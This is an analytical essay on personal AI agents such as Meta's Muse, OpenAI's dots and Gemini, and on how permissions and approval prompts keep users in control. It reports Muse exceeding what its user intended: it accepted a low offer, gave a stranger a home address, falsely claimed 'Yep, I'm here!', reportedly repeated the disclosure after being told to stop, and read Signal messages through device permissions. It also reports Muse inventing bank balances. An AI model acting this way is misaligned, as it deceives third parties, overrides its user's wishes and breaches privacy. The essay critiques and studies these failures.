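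Another process, Sentinel, checks everything that Muse tries to send to the outside world. It looks for an existing policy that authorises the action and asks the user if it finds none, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). It can also block an action outright, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse can't override Sentinel's decision.

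Suppose Ruth lets Muse read her email but not send any, and asks it to follow up on a late delivery. Muse reads the supplier's messages, drafts a complaint and tries to send it. Sentinel finds no policy that covers sending, so Ruth gets an approval prompt. If she grants a standing permission, Muse will send the next complaint without a prompt.

This is safer than relying on the assistant to check its own actions. A language model that an attacker has fooled into forwarding bank statements may also be fooled about whether it needs permission, so it makes sense to have something else check. But while Sentinel can stop Muse from exceeding its permissions, it can't protect Ruth if those permissions are broader than she realised.

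Users also have to trust Meta. SiliconANGLE reports that company policy forbids staff from looking inside a user's virtual machine, though they technically could. Meta plans a version that only the user can unlock.

### What Muse asks about

Meta promises that Muse will check with the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Muse does not ask again before lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. Axios reports that executives wanted to avoid approval fatigue. Users can give Muse read-only access to a service, and can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. They can also see a record of everything Muse has done and plans to do.

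Meta's two examples don't cover selling. If Muse agrees on Marketplace to sell Ruth's old drawing table, it sends no email and buys nothing, but it commits her to a deal and to a visit from a stranger. Meta promotes this kind of use in its launch announcement, which mentions that Muse can negotiate for people and lists selling a car for more among the results they can expect.

Before Muse, Marketplace had a narrower tool, which Meta (2026) announced in March. Sellers can turn on automatic replies to common questions from buyers. Ammon News' *Facebook Marketplace’s new AI ends the “is this available” nightmare* explains that the replies take their facts from the listing, including the price, description and pickup location. Sellers can therefore roughly predict what the tool will write, which they can't do when they hand the whole sale to Muse.

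### The keyboard sale

Robb was selling a Logitech keyboard for 15 Canadian dollars. He put Muse in charge as an experiment, hoping to avoid some haggling, according to Grantham-Philips's (2026) Associated Press article, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*. Robb later posted screenshots of the conversation with the buyer, and CSDN's Chinese-language account, *让AI卖个70元的键盘，结果它把陌生人招上门了！*, uses them to reconstruct the evening of 26 September.

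A buyer named Usman made an offer that Robb considered far too low, and Muse accepted it. Writing from Robb's account, Muse told Usman that he would have to collect the keyboard and gave him Robb's home address. They agreed on a time between 8 and 10 that evening. Usman arrived at about 9:15, photographed the door of the building and wrote that he was there. Muse replied, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb was out. He knew nothing about the offer or the visit, and didn't know that Muse had shared his address.

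Usman waited about 20 minutes, asked why Robb was wasting his time if he didn't want to sell, and left. He also gave Robb a bad review. At 10:27 he received an apology from Robb's account, with the explanation that something had come up and a suggestion to meet another day. Usman replied that he had already driven for half an hour and was interested only if Robb brought the keyboard to him.

When Robb found out, he told Muse, "You gotta never do that again", which is also the headline of TechRadar's article. He told it not to agree to another pickup without checking with him. Muse apologized and acknowledged that its message to Usman looked bad. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*, Robb also told it to stop sharing his address, then had friends test whether it would comply. It gave out the address again. For another item, Muse apparently indicated that Robb would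 take $100 less than his minimum.

David Singleton, a vice president in the Meta division that built Muse, responded publicly that in earlier reports of this kind, Muse had usually been following direct instructions, and that it asks for permission when it needs to. Meta also contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong, and acknowledged the $100 error to the Associated Press without further comment. Robb learned that Muse could share his pickup address because he had chosen "always allow" when he first gave it access to his Marketplace profile, which contained the address. He had assumed that it would still check with him before accepting an offer or telling anyone where he lived. He and Usman made up. Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps but would consider using it again.

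Most of this comes from Robb, who was trying out Muse for an audience. His screenshots support the main events, and Meta has confirmed the pricing error. The claim that Muse shared the address after he told it to stop has weaker support, because it comes from a commentary that repeats his account. One sale also cannot show how often such problems occur. Sheasha wrote on launch day that Muse "can and will still make mistakes".

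### Four decisions in one permission

Singleton and Robb could both be right. Muse may have stayed within the setting Robb chose and still done things he never meant to allow. His "always allow" covered four separate decisions: whether Muse could reply to buyers, accept a price, give out his address, and speak as Robb about his whereabouts.

These decisions are very different for a seller, but Muse carried out each one by sending a buyer a message through Marketplace. A policy that allows such messages would therefore allow both "yes, it's still available" and a home address. The limits that Axios describes would not necessarily have allowed the first and blocked the second. If Robb had restricted Muse to the keyboard, to Marketplace or to one week, it could still have sent every message that Usman received. A permission for a single transaction would have helped only if Robb had given it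 after seeing the buyer and the price.

The table shows which remedies would have helped with each decision.

| Decision | A narrower permission | An approval prompt | Better judgement by Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to buyers | Not needed for routine questions | Would take up most of the time saved | Not needed for routine questions |
| Accept a price | Yes, if software enforces a minimum | Yes | Only partly, since Muse can't know what Robb would accept |
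| Give out the address | Yes, if it requires a confirmed pickup | Yes | Yes, by checking with Robb first |
| Say that Robb is there | Yes, if it rules out such statements | Only if Robb answers at once | Yes, by not stating what it doesn't know |

In Kasbah, Maes's online marketplace, users set a minimum price, so they knew the worst deal an agent could make. Robb also set a minimum for his second item, but it didn't hold. An ordinary program treats a minimum as a fixed limit, while a language model usually, but not always, follows an instruction to respect one. Sentinel could enforce a fixed limit only if it recognised offers in informal messages such as "call it fifty and it's yours". Meta could avoid this problem by making Muse close every deal through a form with a price field, and having Sentinel check that price against the seller's minimum.

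Kinchlow (2026), in *Meta AI Shares Seller’s Address*, reports that Muse gave Usman the pickup address from the listing. Robb had entered it for an eventual buyer, so he wouldn't have wanted a complete ban on sharing it. But he hadn't decided who should get it or when. Most sellers give their address only after they have settled on a buyer and a time when they will be home, and a permission could require the same.

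The user also can't take back an address once the assistant has shared it. If a mistaken disclosure does 50 times as much harm as an appropriate one does good, the assistant should be about 98% sure that sharing is appropriate before it does so without asking. Muse had little basis for such confidence about a stranger who had just made a low offer.

Robb's later instruction may have failed because he gave it to Muse rather than to Sentinel. If "always allow" remained in force, Sentinel would have let the address through whenever Muse forgot or misread the instruction. In that case, Robb needed to change the permission itself. The apology may have made matters worse by leading him to think he had already fixed the problem.

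Whether Muse may accept $10 depends on what Robb wants, but his permission could not have made "I'm here" true, because he was not at home. Muse wrote what a seller would normally write at that point, without knowing whether it was true. That is a more basic mistake than the one in *Laila is in a Meeting*, where the agent misled a participant's father with an accurate statement about background noise.

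By the time Usman was at the door, prompting Robb might have been too late. If Robb missed the prompt, Usman would have been left standing there, and even if Robb saw it, he was somewhere else. Muse needed to ask Robb when Usman suggested coming that evening. It could have told Usman that it would confirm the time later, and he would have waited at home. Friday, the assistant in Electric Elves, often had to delay a meeting to give its user time to answer, but the keyboard sale could have waited until morning.

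An assistant can ask the user at the right moment without asking often. Suppose 12 people write to Ruth about her drawing table. Her assistant sends 40 messages, four people make offers, and one collects the table.

| When the assistant asks Ruth | Number of prompts | Time at 15 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Before every message | 40 | 10 minutes |
| Before responding to an offer or giving out her address | 5 | 75 seconds |
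| Before confirming a pickup, with a minimum price that software enforces | 1 | 15 seconds |

A single prompt could show Ruth the buyer's name, the price, the time, and that the buyer will get her address. She would then control the price and whether her address is shared, and she would know when to be at home. She would also be more likely to read one prompt carefully than the last of 40.

The record of Muse's actions is a poor substitute for such a prompt. If the record is as complete as Meta promises, Robb could have read about the pickup before Usman set out. But he would have had to check it, and he had handed over the sale to avoid having to follow it.

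### What the buyer knew

Usman had taken his wife and daughter along, according to Chatbots Behaving Badly. The messages to him came from Robb's account, in the first person, with no sign that software had written them. Arntz (2026), in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*, points out that Usman was negotiating with Muse without the seller's knowledge. Whatever the deal's legal status, Usman had good reason to think that a person had agreed to meet him.

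A label on the messages would have let Usman ask for Robb's own confirmation before driving across the city. But a label alone might not have been enough, because Usman could reasonably have assumed that Robb's software had the authority to make a deal, just as customers usually assume that a shop assistant can agree to a price. It would have been more useful for Muse to add that Robb hadn't yet confirmed the pickup.

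Sellers may have reason to dislike labels, because a buyer who knows that software is replying might make dozens of absurd offers to see which it accepts, or try to trick it into revealing the seller's lowest price. That is a real disadvantage, but it results from the seller's choice to use an assistant. Hiding the assistant passes some of the risk to buyers, who don't know they need to be careful.

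Labels can also protect the user. Usman's bad review was about Robb, and anyone who reads it will blame Robb rather than the software he used. Unlabelled messages also make it harder for people to believe the user later. CSDN takes the apology at 10:27 to be from Robb himself, but it came from the same account as "Yep, I'm here!", and Usman couldn't tell from the message who had written it. If Ruth's client discovers that an assistant has been writing as Ruth, the client may wonder whether Ruth wrote any of the warm messages sent in her name.

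### When the assistant phones

People objected to software that passes for a person long before Muse. In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that made phone calls for its users, by playing recordings of calls to a hair salon and a restaurant. The voice said "um" and "mm-hmm" and didn't mention that it was software. Many critics thought this was deceptive, and Google promised to build in disclosure. When Google demonstrated Duplex to reporters that summer, the calls began with an explanation that the caller was Google's automated booking service and was recording the conversation. The people who answered could still take a booking, so the disclosure did little to disadvantage Google's users.

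Muse began making calls for paying subscribers in November 2026. *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026) reports that it can schedule appointments, make reservations and wait on hold. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) notes that Muse calls businesses in the US and compares it with Google's Call for Me. Making these calls is a narrower job than running a Marketplace listing. A user who asks for a table for four at 7:00 has already decided most of what Muse will agree to, and restaurants expect calls from strangers.

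The wording of the introduction still matters. Bland, whose service lets software make phone calls, shows Muse users how to connect to it. In its sample request, the user asks Muse to call a number, "introduce yourself as my assistant", and ask about closing time. That introduction is true, but someone who hears it in a natural voice may imagine a human secretary. Duplex removed this ambiguity by including the word "automated" in its introduction, which would also work at the start of a Muse call.

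Bland can also give Muse its own phone number for calls and texts. A separate number would help regular contacts tell the user from the assistant, if they know whose number it is. Usman had no such clue because Robb and Muse shared an account.

In September, Meta tested AI agent calls in a way that could mislead the user. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) reports that people in a call centre made some of the calls. *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls* (TechSpot, 2026), citing Reuters, adds that Meta turned on the test for half of its employees, who could opt out, and that one call ended with a racist remark. Staff also raised concerns about sensitive information. Someone who is happy for software to ask a clinic about test results may not want a stranger in a call centre to do it. Google had used people too, and told *The New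 York Times* in 2019 that about a quarter of Duplex calls started with a human caller.

A business that gets such a call is right to think it is talking to a person, but the user may wrongly believe that only software is involved. An assistant that sometimes relies on people should therefore tell its user this before it passes on the details of a call, while the user can still decide to make the call themselves.

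Calls to private individuals need more care than calls to businesses. A restaurant publishes its number so anyone can book a table, while Ruth's client gave her a number so Ruth could call. Keverenge reports that Grok Bot, a rival assistant from Elon Musk's X, can already phone individuals, but only those who have consented.

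## Reading messages across apps and devices: Gemini, Muse and Apple's new controls

An assistant has to read a user's messages before it can reroute calls or messages. Ruth's assistant, for example, learned from old messages that her client prefers texts. Phones and computers offer several ways to read messages in other apps, and users would recognize only one of them as connecting an app.

### How an assistant gets at other apps' messages

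With a connector, Ruth picks a service from a list, logs in and agrees to let the assistant fetch her email or calendar. She can see the service in the list afterwards and remove it. The other routes use permissions that Apple and Google created for different kinds of software.

| Route | Its usual purpose | What an assistant can read with it |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | Sharing one service's data with another program | Data from the service the user chose |
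| Notification access (Android) | Showing a phone's alerts on a smartwatch | The text of notifications from other apps |
| Accessibility (Mac) | Helping people with disabilities operate a computer | Text in other apps' windows |
| Screen recording (Mac) | Sharing a screen in a video call | Anything on the display |
| Full Disk Access (Mac) | Backing up the whole computer | Files that other apps have stored, including messages, mail and browsing history |

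Android's notification access lets an app press the buttons in a notification, such as "reply", as well as read it. The accessibility permission lets an app click and type in other apps' windows. An assistant with both accessibility and screen recording permissions can open a chat app, scroll to a conversation and read it much as a person at the keyboard would.

Full Disk Access is the least selective of the five. Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, complains that his Mac spam filter needs only the user's mail but has to request a permission that also covers their chats and browsing history.

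### Why encryption doesn't help

The messaging app Signal encrypts messages end to end, so only the recipient's devices, not Signal's own servers, can decrypt them. The recipient's phone then displays the decrypted text, often in a notification first, and any software with permission to look at the notification or the screen can read it. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) points out that an assistant that does this hasn't broken the encryption.

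Muse runs on a computer in Meta's cloud, so it has to send the message's text off the phone to use it. A message that no server could read on its way to the recipient can then be read on a server. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Signal's president, Whittaker (2026), writes that Signal has no control over where a message goes once an assistant has captured it. Users can set Signal to leave the text out of notifications, which closes one route, but they then have to open the app to find out whether a message is urgent.

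### What "off" meant in Gemini

In June 2025 Google told users by email that from 7 July its AI assistant, Gemini, would be able to use Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and Utilities (such as alarms and volume) "whether your Gemini Apps Activity is on or off". That setting controls what Gemini remembers and what Google may use to train its models. Before the change, according to Laptop Mag, turning it off also stopped Gemini from placing calls and sending texts.

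Google said that with the setting off, it still wouldn't save requests to the user's history or train on them, but would keep the data for up to 72 hours for "service reliability and safety checks". The change meant that someone who wanted no history could now ask Gemini to tell a friend on WhatsApp that they were running late.

Laptop Mag objected that Google had quietly redefined "off". Gemini's settings now had a separate switch for each app, which Google turned on by default and without a prompt, even for people who had turned tracking off. Users also couldn't see or delete the data during the 72 hours. The article contradicts its opening claim that readers can't opt out by later explaining how to do so, but its complaint about the default is fair.

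The old setting controlled both whether Google kept a record and whether Gemini could use the user's apps. Some people had presumably turned it off to avoid leaving a record, and others to keep Gemini away from their messages. Google couldn't tell the two groups apart. Separating the choices was an improvement, but Google should have left the new switches off until the user first asked Gemini to send a message, and then asked for permission. That would have respected the second group's choice and required only one tap from the first.

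Laptop Mag's examples are all commands, so the dispute was mostly about what Gemini could do when asked. The complaints about Muse a year later concerned messages that people hadn't asked it to read.

### Jason Aten's Mac

In September 2026, *Inc.* magazine columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse had monitored the notifications on his Mac, including those from Apple's Messages app, although he had never given it that access. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that the feature was "entirely opt-in". A user would have to turn on Full Disk Access in the Mac's settings and a Messages connector in Muse. Aten said he had done neither, Grantham-Philips reports.

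The Mac developer Jeff Johnson was sure that Aten had granted Full Disk Access and wouldn't admit it, even to himself. Tsai quotes this accusation, but his description of the setting suggests why such a dispute is hard to settle. A Mac app can't request Full Disk Access through a standard dialog box, so each developer writes its own instructions for manually adding the app to a list deep in the system settings. It would be difficult to do this by accident, but easy to follow the instructions while setting up a new app without realizing how much access they grant. Users also have no way to see what an app did with the access.

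Aten and Stone could also both have been right. Two months later, Reuters found that Muse could read messages on a Mac through the accessibility and screenshot tools, without a connector, so Stone's two steps were not the only way. If Aten had given permission for those tools during setup, Muse could have read his notifications on the screen while Full Disk Access was off, though nobody has shown that this happened.

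### A reminder about a sister's message

Reuters saw more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted behaviour by Muse. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) reports that one employee was using Muse on her own phone when it reminded her to answer her sister on Signal. She called this "an extreme privacy violation" and wrote that she hadn't given Muse access to other apps and didn't recall being asked. A colleague who had received messages about apps he hadn't connected found that his Muse had permission to read Android notifications by default.

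Reuters then worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, to test Muse by asking it to read Signal messages on several kinds of device. On an Android phone, Muse took the text from notifications, and on an Apple laptop it used the accessibility and screenshot tools. In both cases it relied on permissions from its initial setup and bypassed the connectors. The same requests failed on an iPhone, as *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports. This fits the iPhone's design, which generally doesn't let one app read another's notifications.

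The tests are good evidence that Muse can read Signal messages on two common kinds of device. But the testers asked it to read them, so the evidence that it also does this without being asked comes from the employees' posts.

It is less clear whether the employee had agreed. Meta called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Ma (2026), in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*, reports the company's explanation that Android users must opt in to notification access for any app, and that Mac users must allow accessibility and screen recording and then confirm this on a settings screen. Meta also said that its staff use different versions of Muse from the public. The colleague's word "default" seems to contradict Meta's account of permissions, but they could both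 be true if Muse's setup routinely asks for notification access and most people tap through the request. Whittaker likewise says that agents encourage users to grant deep permissions during setup.

### Bank balances that Muse may have made up

Another employee was chatting with Muse about tides and fishing weather when it gave him the balances of a Capital One account and a Charles Schwab account, to the cent. He had never discussed banking with Muse or shared his bank details, and he feared the figures belonged to someone else. Colleagues received messages about a childcare request they hadn't made, orders they hadn't placed and a coffee table they weren't buying.

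A member of Meta's Superintelligence team explained internally that built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions, and that it seemed to hallucinate, or make things up, when it had nothing real to report. He added that the inventions tended towards "the most uncomfortable topics", such as money and security. Meta's spokesperson also attributed many of the messages to hallucination and said the company had already dealt with them. Ma describes the messages as confirmed hallucinations, but Reuters could not establish whether Muse had invented the figures or shown people someone else's.

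Hallucination seems the more likely explanation. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, which should make it hard for one person's data to reach another, and a language model can invent an exact figure like $2,722.58 as easily as a round one. The employee couldn't check the balances because the accounts weren't his. Meta could search its records for any Muse that had read those two balances, but its rule against staff looking inside users' virtual machines would make this harder.

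The employee could, however, open Signal and check whether her sister was waiting for a reply, and the tests showed how Muse could have known about the message. Meta would need separate fixes to stop Muse from reading Signal and to stop it from hallucinating details such as bank balances.

The built-in prompts themselves also seem like a mistake. LookOut could always do nothing, which is much harder for an assistant under pressure to say something.

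Invented messages do more harm when the assistant can also read real ones. Suppose Ruth's assistant tells her that the client wants to meet at 3:00 instead of 2:00. It may have read this in WhatsApp, but if it made the message up and she changes her plans, she will keep the client waiting for an hour. A link to the original message in every such report would let her check, and would also show her which apps the assistant was reading.

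### Apple's controls and Signal's block

On 2 October 2026 Apple published a notice for developers about Full Disk Access, a permission that largely bypasses the Mac's usual privacy controls so that backup apps can work. Apple said some developers were using it in ways that could expose people's files, mail, messages and browsing history "without users' full knowledge and understanding". It expected the risk to "grow substantially" as AI agents became more capable and autonomous. It promised more controls so that people could grant this level of access only through "very explicit user action", but didn't yet describe them. Apple named no company, though the notice came soon after Aten's report. Tsai quotes the notice at length, and *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS* (Moren, 2026) gives the same wording.

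By mid-November the controls were in the second test version of macOS 27.3. Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, describes how they work:

- Apple has split the setting for controlling the device and its data in two. One part is for accessibility, and the other, "System & App Protection Override", is for apps that need to get past the usual protections.
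- Users can limit an app to particular folders or other apps, and can make it ask each time it needs access.
- An indicator appears in the menu bar when one app controls another through the override.

In *macOS 27.3 gives users more say over what AI agents can access*, Pandey (2026) also mentions stronger warnings before a user grants Full Disk Access. Bot Mutiny reports that Apple told Reuters the update restricts the accessibility route.

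The option to limit an app to certain folders or apps looks like the most valuable change. Ruth could let an assistant work in her calendar and her drawings folder but keep it out of her chats, and she would only have to decide this once. Being asked each time gives her more control in theory, but an assistant that looks at the screen all day could ask so often that she starts approving requests without thinking. Early testers complained that the indicator also appears for harmless tools, such as apps that arrange windows, and that they can't dismiss it. People soon ignore a warning that is always there, and this one shows only that an app has control, not what the app has read.

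Apple's new rules apply only to new requests, so existing permissions stay valid. This avoids breaking people's backups, but if someone tapped through Muse's setup in September, Muse keeps the access they granted then, including any they have forgotten about. Apple could ask these users once whether they still want to allow it.

On 20 November, Signal began blocking screenshots of its app on iPhones with iOS 27. On Android, it blocks them when it can detect an AI assistant trying to capture the screen. Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, welcomes this as a useful barrier, especially because Signal turned it on by default. The block is aimed mainly at Siri AI and Gemini, the assistants that Apple and Google build into their own systems. Signal did something similar in 2025 to keep its messages out of Recall, a Windows feature that takes regular screenshots.

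This block would probably not have kept the sister's message from Muse, which read notifications on Android. Muse did use screenshots on the Mac, but Whittaker writes that Signal can't yet offer the block there without badly harming the app for its users. She wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers a simple way to keep assistants out of an app, including its screen, stored files and notifications. This would protect messages even if the user had misunderstood a permission. It would also stop users from letting an assistant read their own chats, unless each app let them turn the protection off.

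### Agreeing once and forgetting

Meta's defence of Muse depends on users having opted in. Consent can remain valid after someone forgets giving it. For example, if Ruth forgets that she allowed her dentist to text her, the reminders are still fine, because she knew what she was agreeing to and the texts are what anyone would expect. Each text also shows her that the arrangement is still in place, and she can end it.

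Notification access meets these conditions less well. A user who reads Android's request carefully will learn that the app can see notifications, and Signal messages appear in notifications, so she has literally agreed. But Muse also has a list of connectors, and Meta tells users that they have full control over which apps they connect. She could reasonably conclude that Muse can't see an app that isn't on the list. The two screens give conflicting impressions, and she is more likely to remember the list. She may not find out about the access for weeks, until the assistant mentions something she didn't think it could see.

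Meta can fairly reply that an assistant needs to see a lot to be useful, and that the company can't explain every consequence of a permission in advance, but Muse could still ask when a consequence first arises. The first time it was about to use a notification from Signal, it could tell the user that Signal messages appear in notifications and ask whether it should read them. It should ask as soon as it sees which app sent the notification, before using the text, so that it hasn't already read a message if the user says no. A user who said yes would have agreed to something specific. If 25 apps on Ruth's phone send notifications, she would see at most 25 such prompts, probably spread over several weeks, and fewer if Muse ignored most of the apps.

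Meta's separate checker, Sentinel, doesn't fill this gap because it examines what Muse tries to send to the outside world. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that an agent takes in data within seconds of getting access. A user can withdraw access later, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has already seen.

### The people who wrote the messages

Even an ideal prompt would ask only the employee, not her sister, who sent the message. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech told Grantham-Philips that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads messages from friends and family, who may never have agreed to it.

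Ruth's sister can't stop Ruth from reading her messages aloud at dinner, but Ruth would choose which ones to read and would probably leave out the one about her sister's divorce. An assistant with notification access reads them all, and it may keep them for longer than her sister intended. If her sister sets a Signal message to disappear after a day, Signal deletes it from both phones but can't delete an assistant's copy.

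The sender can do little about this alone, especially in a group. Suppose one person in ten uses an assistant that reads their messages. If the sister writes to a family group with 11 other members, the chance that at least one of them has such an assistant is 1 − 0.9¹¹, about 69%, whether or not she has one on her own phone.

Asking every sender for permission would be impractical, and most people wouldn't object to an assistant that reads "running late" and adjusts a calendar. A chat app could instead show the members of a conversation that an assistant can read it, as video-call software shows that someone is recording. The sister could then save the news about her divorce for a phone call. The app would first have to know that an assistant was reading. Whittaker reports that Signal has spent months on forensic work just to find out how the assistants on Android and iOS reach its data.

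Regulators have begun to ask about these people too. According to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026), Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced on 23 November that he was leading a multi-state investigation of Muse. His office gave Meta 30 days to hand over documents, including any about the creation of a profile or page "for every person in the user's life". The demand doesn't prove that such profiles exist, but Meta says Muse learns about the people its users interact with, partly from what each user has "chosen to share". For the employee's sister, that would include messages she had sent to only one person.

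## Asking before acting: OpenAI's dots, OpenClaw and a research simulator

Apple's new controls limit what an assistant can read. Meta and OpenAI limit what it does partly through approval prompts, which let an action go ahead only if the user says yes. These prompts keep the user in charge only if the user sees them in time, understands them and would refuse a bad action.

### One dot on several channels

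On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, personal agents that each have their own computer and browser in the cloud and keep working between conversations. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and that users can reach the same dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams without losing context. Texting followed a month later as a test for some paying subscribers in the US.

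Suppose Ruth asks her dot to prepare slides for a planning meeting, sends it a drawing through Teams, and later gets a text from it because the agenda has changed. The conversation has used three channels, but only Ruth and her dot have taken part. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a dot can text only its own user, only that user can text it, and neither the dot nor OpenAI can access the user's other text conversations. Ruth's dot therefore can't use texting to tell a client that she is late or to read her sister's messages. If she also connects her email account, she needs another way to limit what the dot does there.

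Texting could make approval prompts more useful, because people can answer a text away from their desks. But a dot also sends its user unrequested texts with updates it judges relevant. If Ruth gets ten updates for every question that needs an answer, she may stop checking its texts promptly.

Keverenge reports that when a dot does research on its own initiative, it uses read-only tools, so it can't change anything. Custom Rules can block particular actions or make the dot ask first, and only the user can do some sensitive jobs, such as changing a password. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* adds that users can pause a dot at any time. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that the redesigned phone app has an activity view that shows what a dot is doing in the background and lets the user stop or redirect it.

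One of OpenAI's demonstrations shows a prompt working well. A dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar, and suggests two meals with prices. The user picks one, and the dot shows the order details and waits for approval before placing it. The user decides whether to order and what to eat, and can still refuse after seeing the final order. Two prompts are reasonable for a meal but would be tiresome before every small task.

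OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives more examples. A dot might notice that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. It might also spot a scheduling conflict at an event the user is organising and help rearrange the volunteers' shifts. OpenAI mentions approval for the refund but not for the shifts, although a new rota affects many more people. Perhaps the dot only drafts the rota, but Ruth would be wise to write a Custom Rule requiring it to ask before it tells the volunteers anything.

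OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said people could delegate to a dot as they would to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff", according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Employers usually give a new chief of staff more freedom after seeing how they handle small matters. Similarly, LookOut's manual mode showed users when the software would have acted, so they could judge it before letting it act.

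A dot's suggestions can serve the same purpose. Ortiz had been sceptical of proactive agents, but when she tried a dot, she was amazed by what it noticed without further input from her. This is one reporter's experience, and she was praising the dot's observations rather than anything it did on her behalf. A user who is impressed by a dot's suggestions should still be careful about letting it act on them, because a suggestion can be worth reading without being reliable enough to act on.

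### Permissions and questions that expire

OpenAI's @ChatGPT, a separate feature for Slack and Teams, offers a compromise between asking every time and "always allow". According to OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams*, Slack users may see an "Allow for a week" option, which saves their chosen level of access for seven days. If Ruth grants access for a single project and forgets about it, the permission expires by itself. If she uses it all year, she answers about 52 prompts, few enough to read. But an assistant can do a lot of harm in a week, so the permission also needs limits on what it covers.

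Requests for approval can also expire, and the user then has to ask @ChatGPT again, so silence counts as a refusal. Friday, the assistant in Electric Elves, often acted alone when no answer came, because colleagues were waiting in a meeting room. Treating silence as a refusal is better when a delay does little harm. It also protects people who haven't seen the question.

In a Slack conversation with several people, it can be unclear whom a task is for, a problem a private assistant doesn't have. @ChatGPT may therefore ask one of them to confirm that the task is for them, even if that person has already chosen "Allow for a week". One person's approval also doesn't let the others use that person's connected apps. Without that limit, a colleague could ask for the contents of Ruth's calendar in a shared channel and get them because she had approved a request of her own on Monday.

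### What a 93% approval rate means

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, could originally read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Users approved about 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The company concluded that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them, and says this approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Axios reports that Meta's executives also cited reflexive approval as a reason for Muse to ask less.

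A developer who asks Claude Code to fix a bug usually wants it to edit the file and run the tests, so even an attentive developer would approve nearly every prompt. The 93% figure therefore doesn't prove that people were careless.

Let w be the share of proposed actions that a user would want after reading carefully, and let e be the share of unwanted actions that the user approves anyway. If the user approves every wanted action, the approval rate is

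w + (1 − w)e.

Very different users can have the same approval rate:

| Proposed actions the user wants | Unwanted actions the user approves | Approval rate | Unwanted actions approved per 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 0% | 93% | 0 |
| 86% | 50% | 93% | 7 |
| 30% | 90% | 93% | 63 |

The top row shows a careful user with a good assistant. In the bottom row, the assistant is usually wrong and the user rarely stops it. The middle row may be the most worrying in practice, because the assistant is right often enough that the user sees little reason to read the prompts.

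To tell these cases apart, a company has to estimate e. It could measure how long users take to answer each prompt. If people approve a long command in half a second, they haven't read it. The company could also include an occasional harmless test request that no attentive user would accept, though users might resent being tested. Anthropic's observation that attention falls as prompts accumulate is a good reason to think e is above zero, but the company can't tell from the approval rate how far above.

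Anthropic also found that experienced users let Claude Code act without prompts about twice as often as new users, but interrupted it more often while it was working. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for signs that the work was going wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that this requires enough technical knowledge and attention to notice problems. This approach would suit Ruth badly, because she doesn't watch her assistant while she drives to a meeting.

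### The asking rule for an inattentive user

Under Horvitz's rule for when to ask, applied earlier to a call during Ruth's client meeting, her assistant should ask when the probability that she wants the call is between 0.25 and 0.9375. Those limits assume that she always answers the assistant's question correctly, and approval fatigue changes both of them.

As before, p is the probability that Ruth wants the call, b the benefit if she does, k the harm if she doesn't, and c the bother of a question. If she wants the call, she approves it and gains b. If she doesn't want it, she approves it by mistake with probability e and loses k. She pays c either way. Asking is therefore worth

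pb − (1 − p)ek − c.

With b = 2, k = 8 and c = 0.5, suppose that Ruth approves half of the calls she doesn't want, so e = 0.5. The value of asking is then

2p − 4(1 − p) − 0.5 = 6p − 4.5.

Doing nothing is worth zero, so asking beats it when 6p is greater than 4.5, or p > 0.75.

Forwarding the call without asking is worth 2p − 8(1 − p), or 10p − 8. Asking beats forwarding when

6p − 4.5 > 10p − 8,

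which simplifies to 3.5 > 4p, or p < 0.875. The assistant should therefore ask only when p is between 0.75 and 0.875.

For any value of e below 1, the lower limit is (c + ek)/(b + ek) and the upper limit is 1 − c/((1 − e)k). With the same figures for b, k and c, these give:

| Unwanted calls that Ruth approves | When the assistant should ask |
|---|---|
| None | p between 0.25 and 0.94 |
| One in ten | p between 0.46 and 0.93 |
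| One in four | p between 0.63 and 0.92 |
| Half | p between 0.75 and 0.88 |
| Seven in ten | Never |

The range in which the assistant should ask shrinks to nothing when Ruth approves about 69% of the calls she doesn't want. At higher rates, the questions prevent too few mistakes to be worth the bother, so the assistant should forward calls above 0.8 and leave the rest alone.

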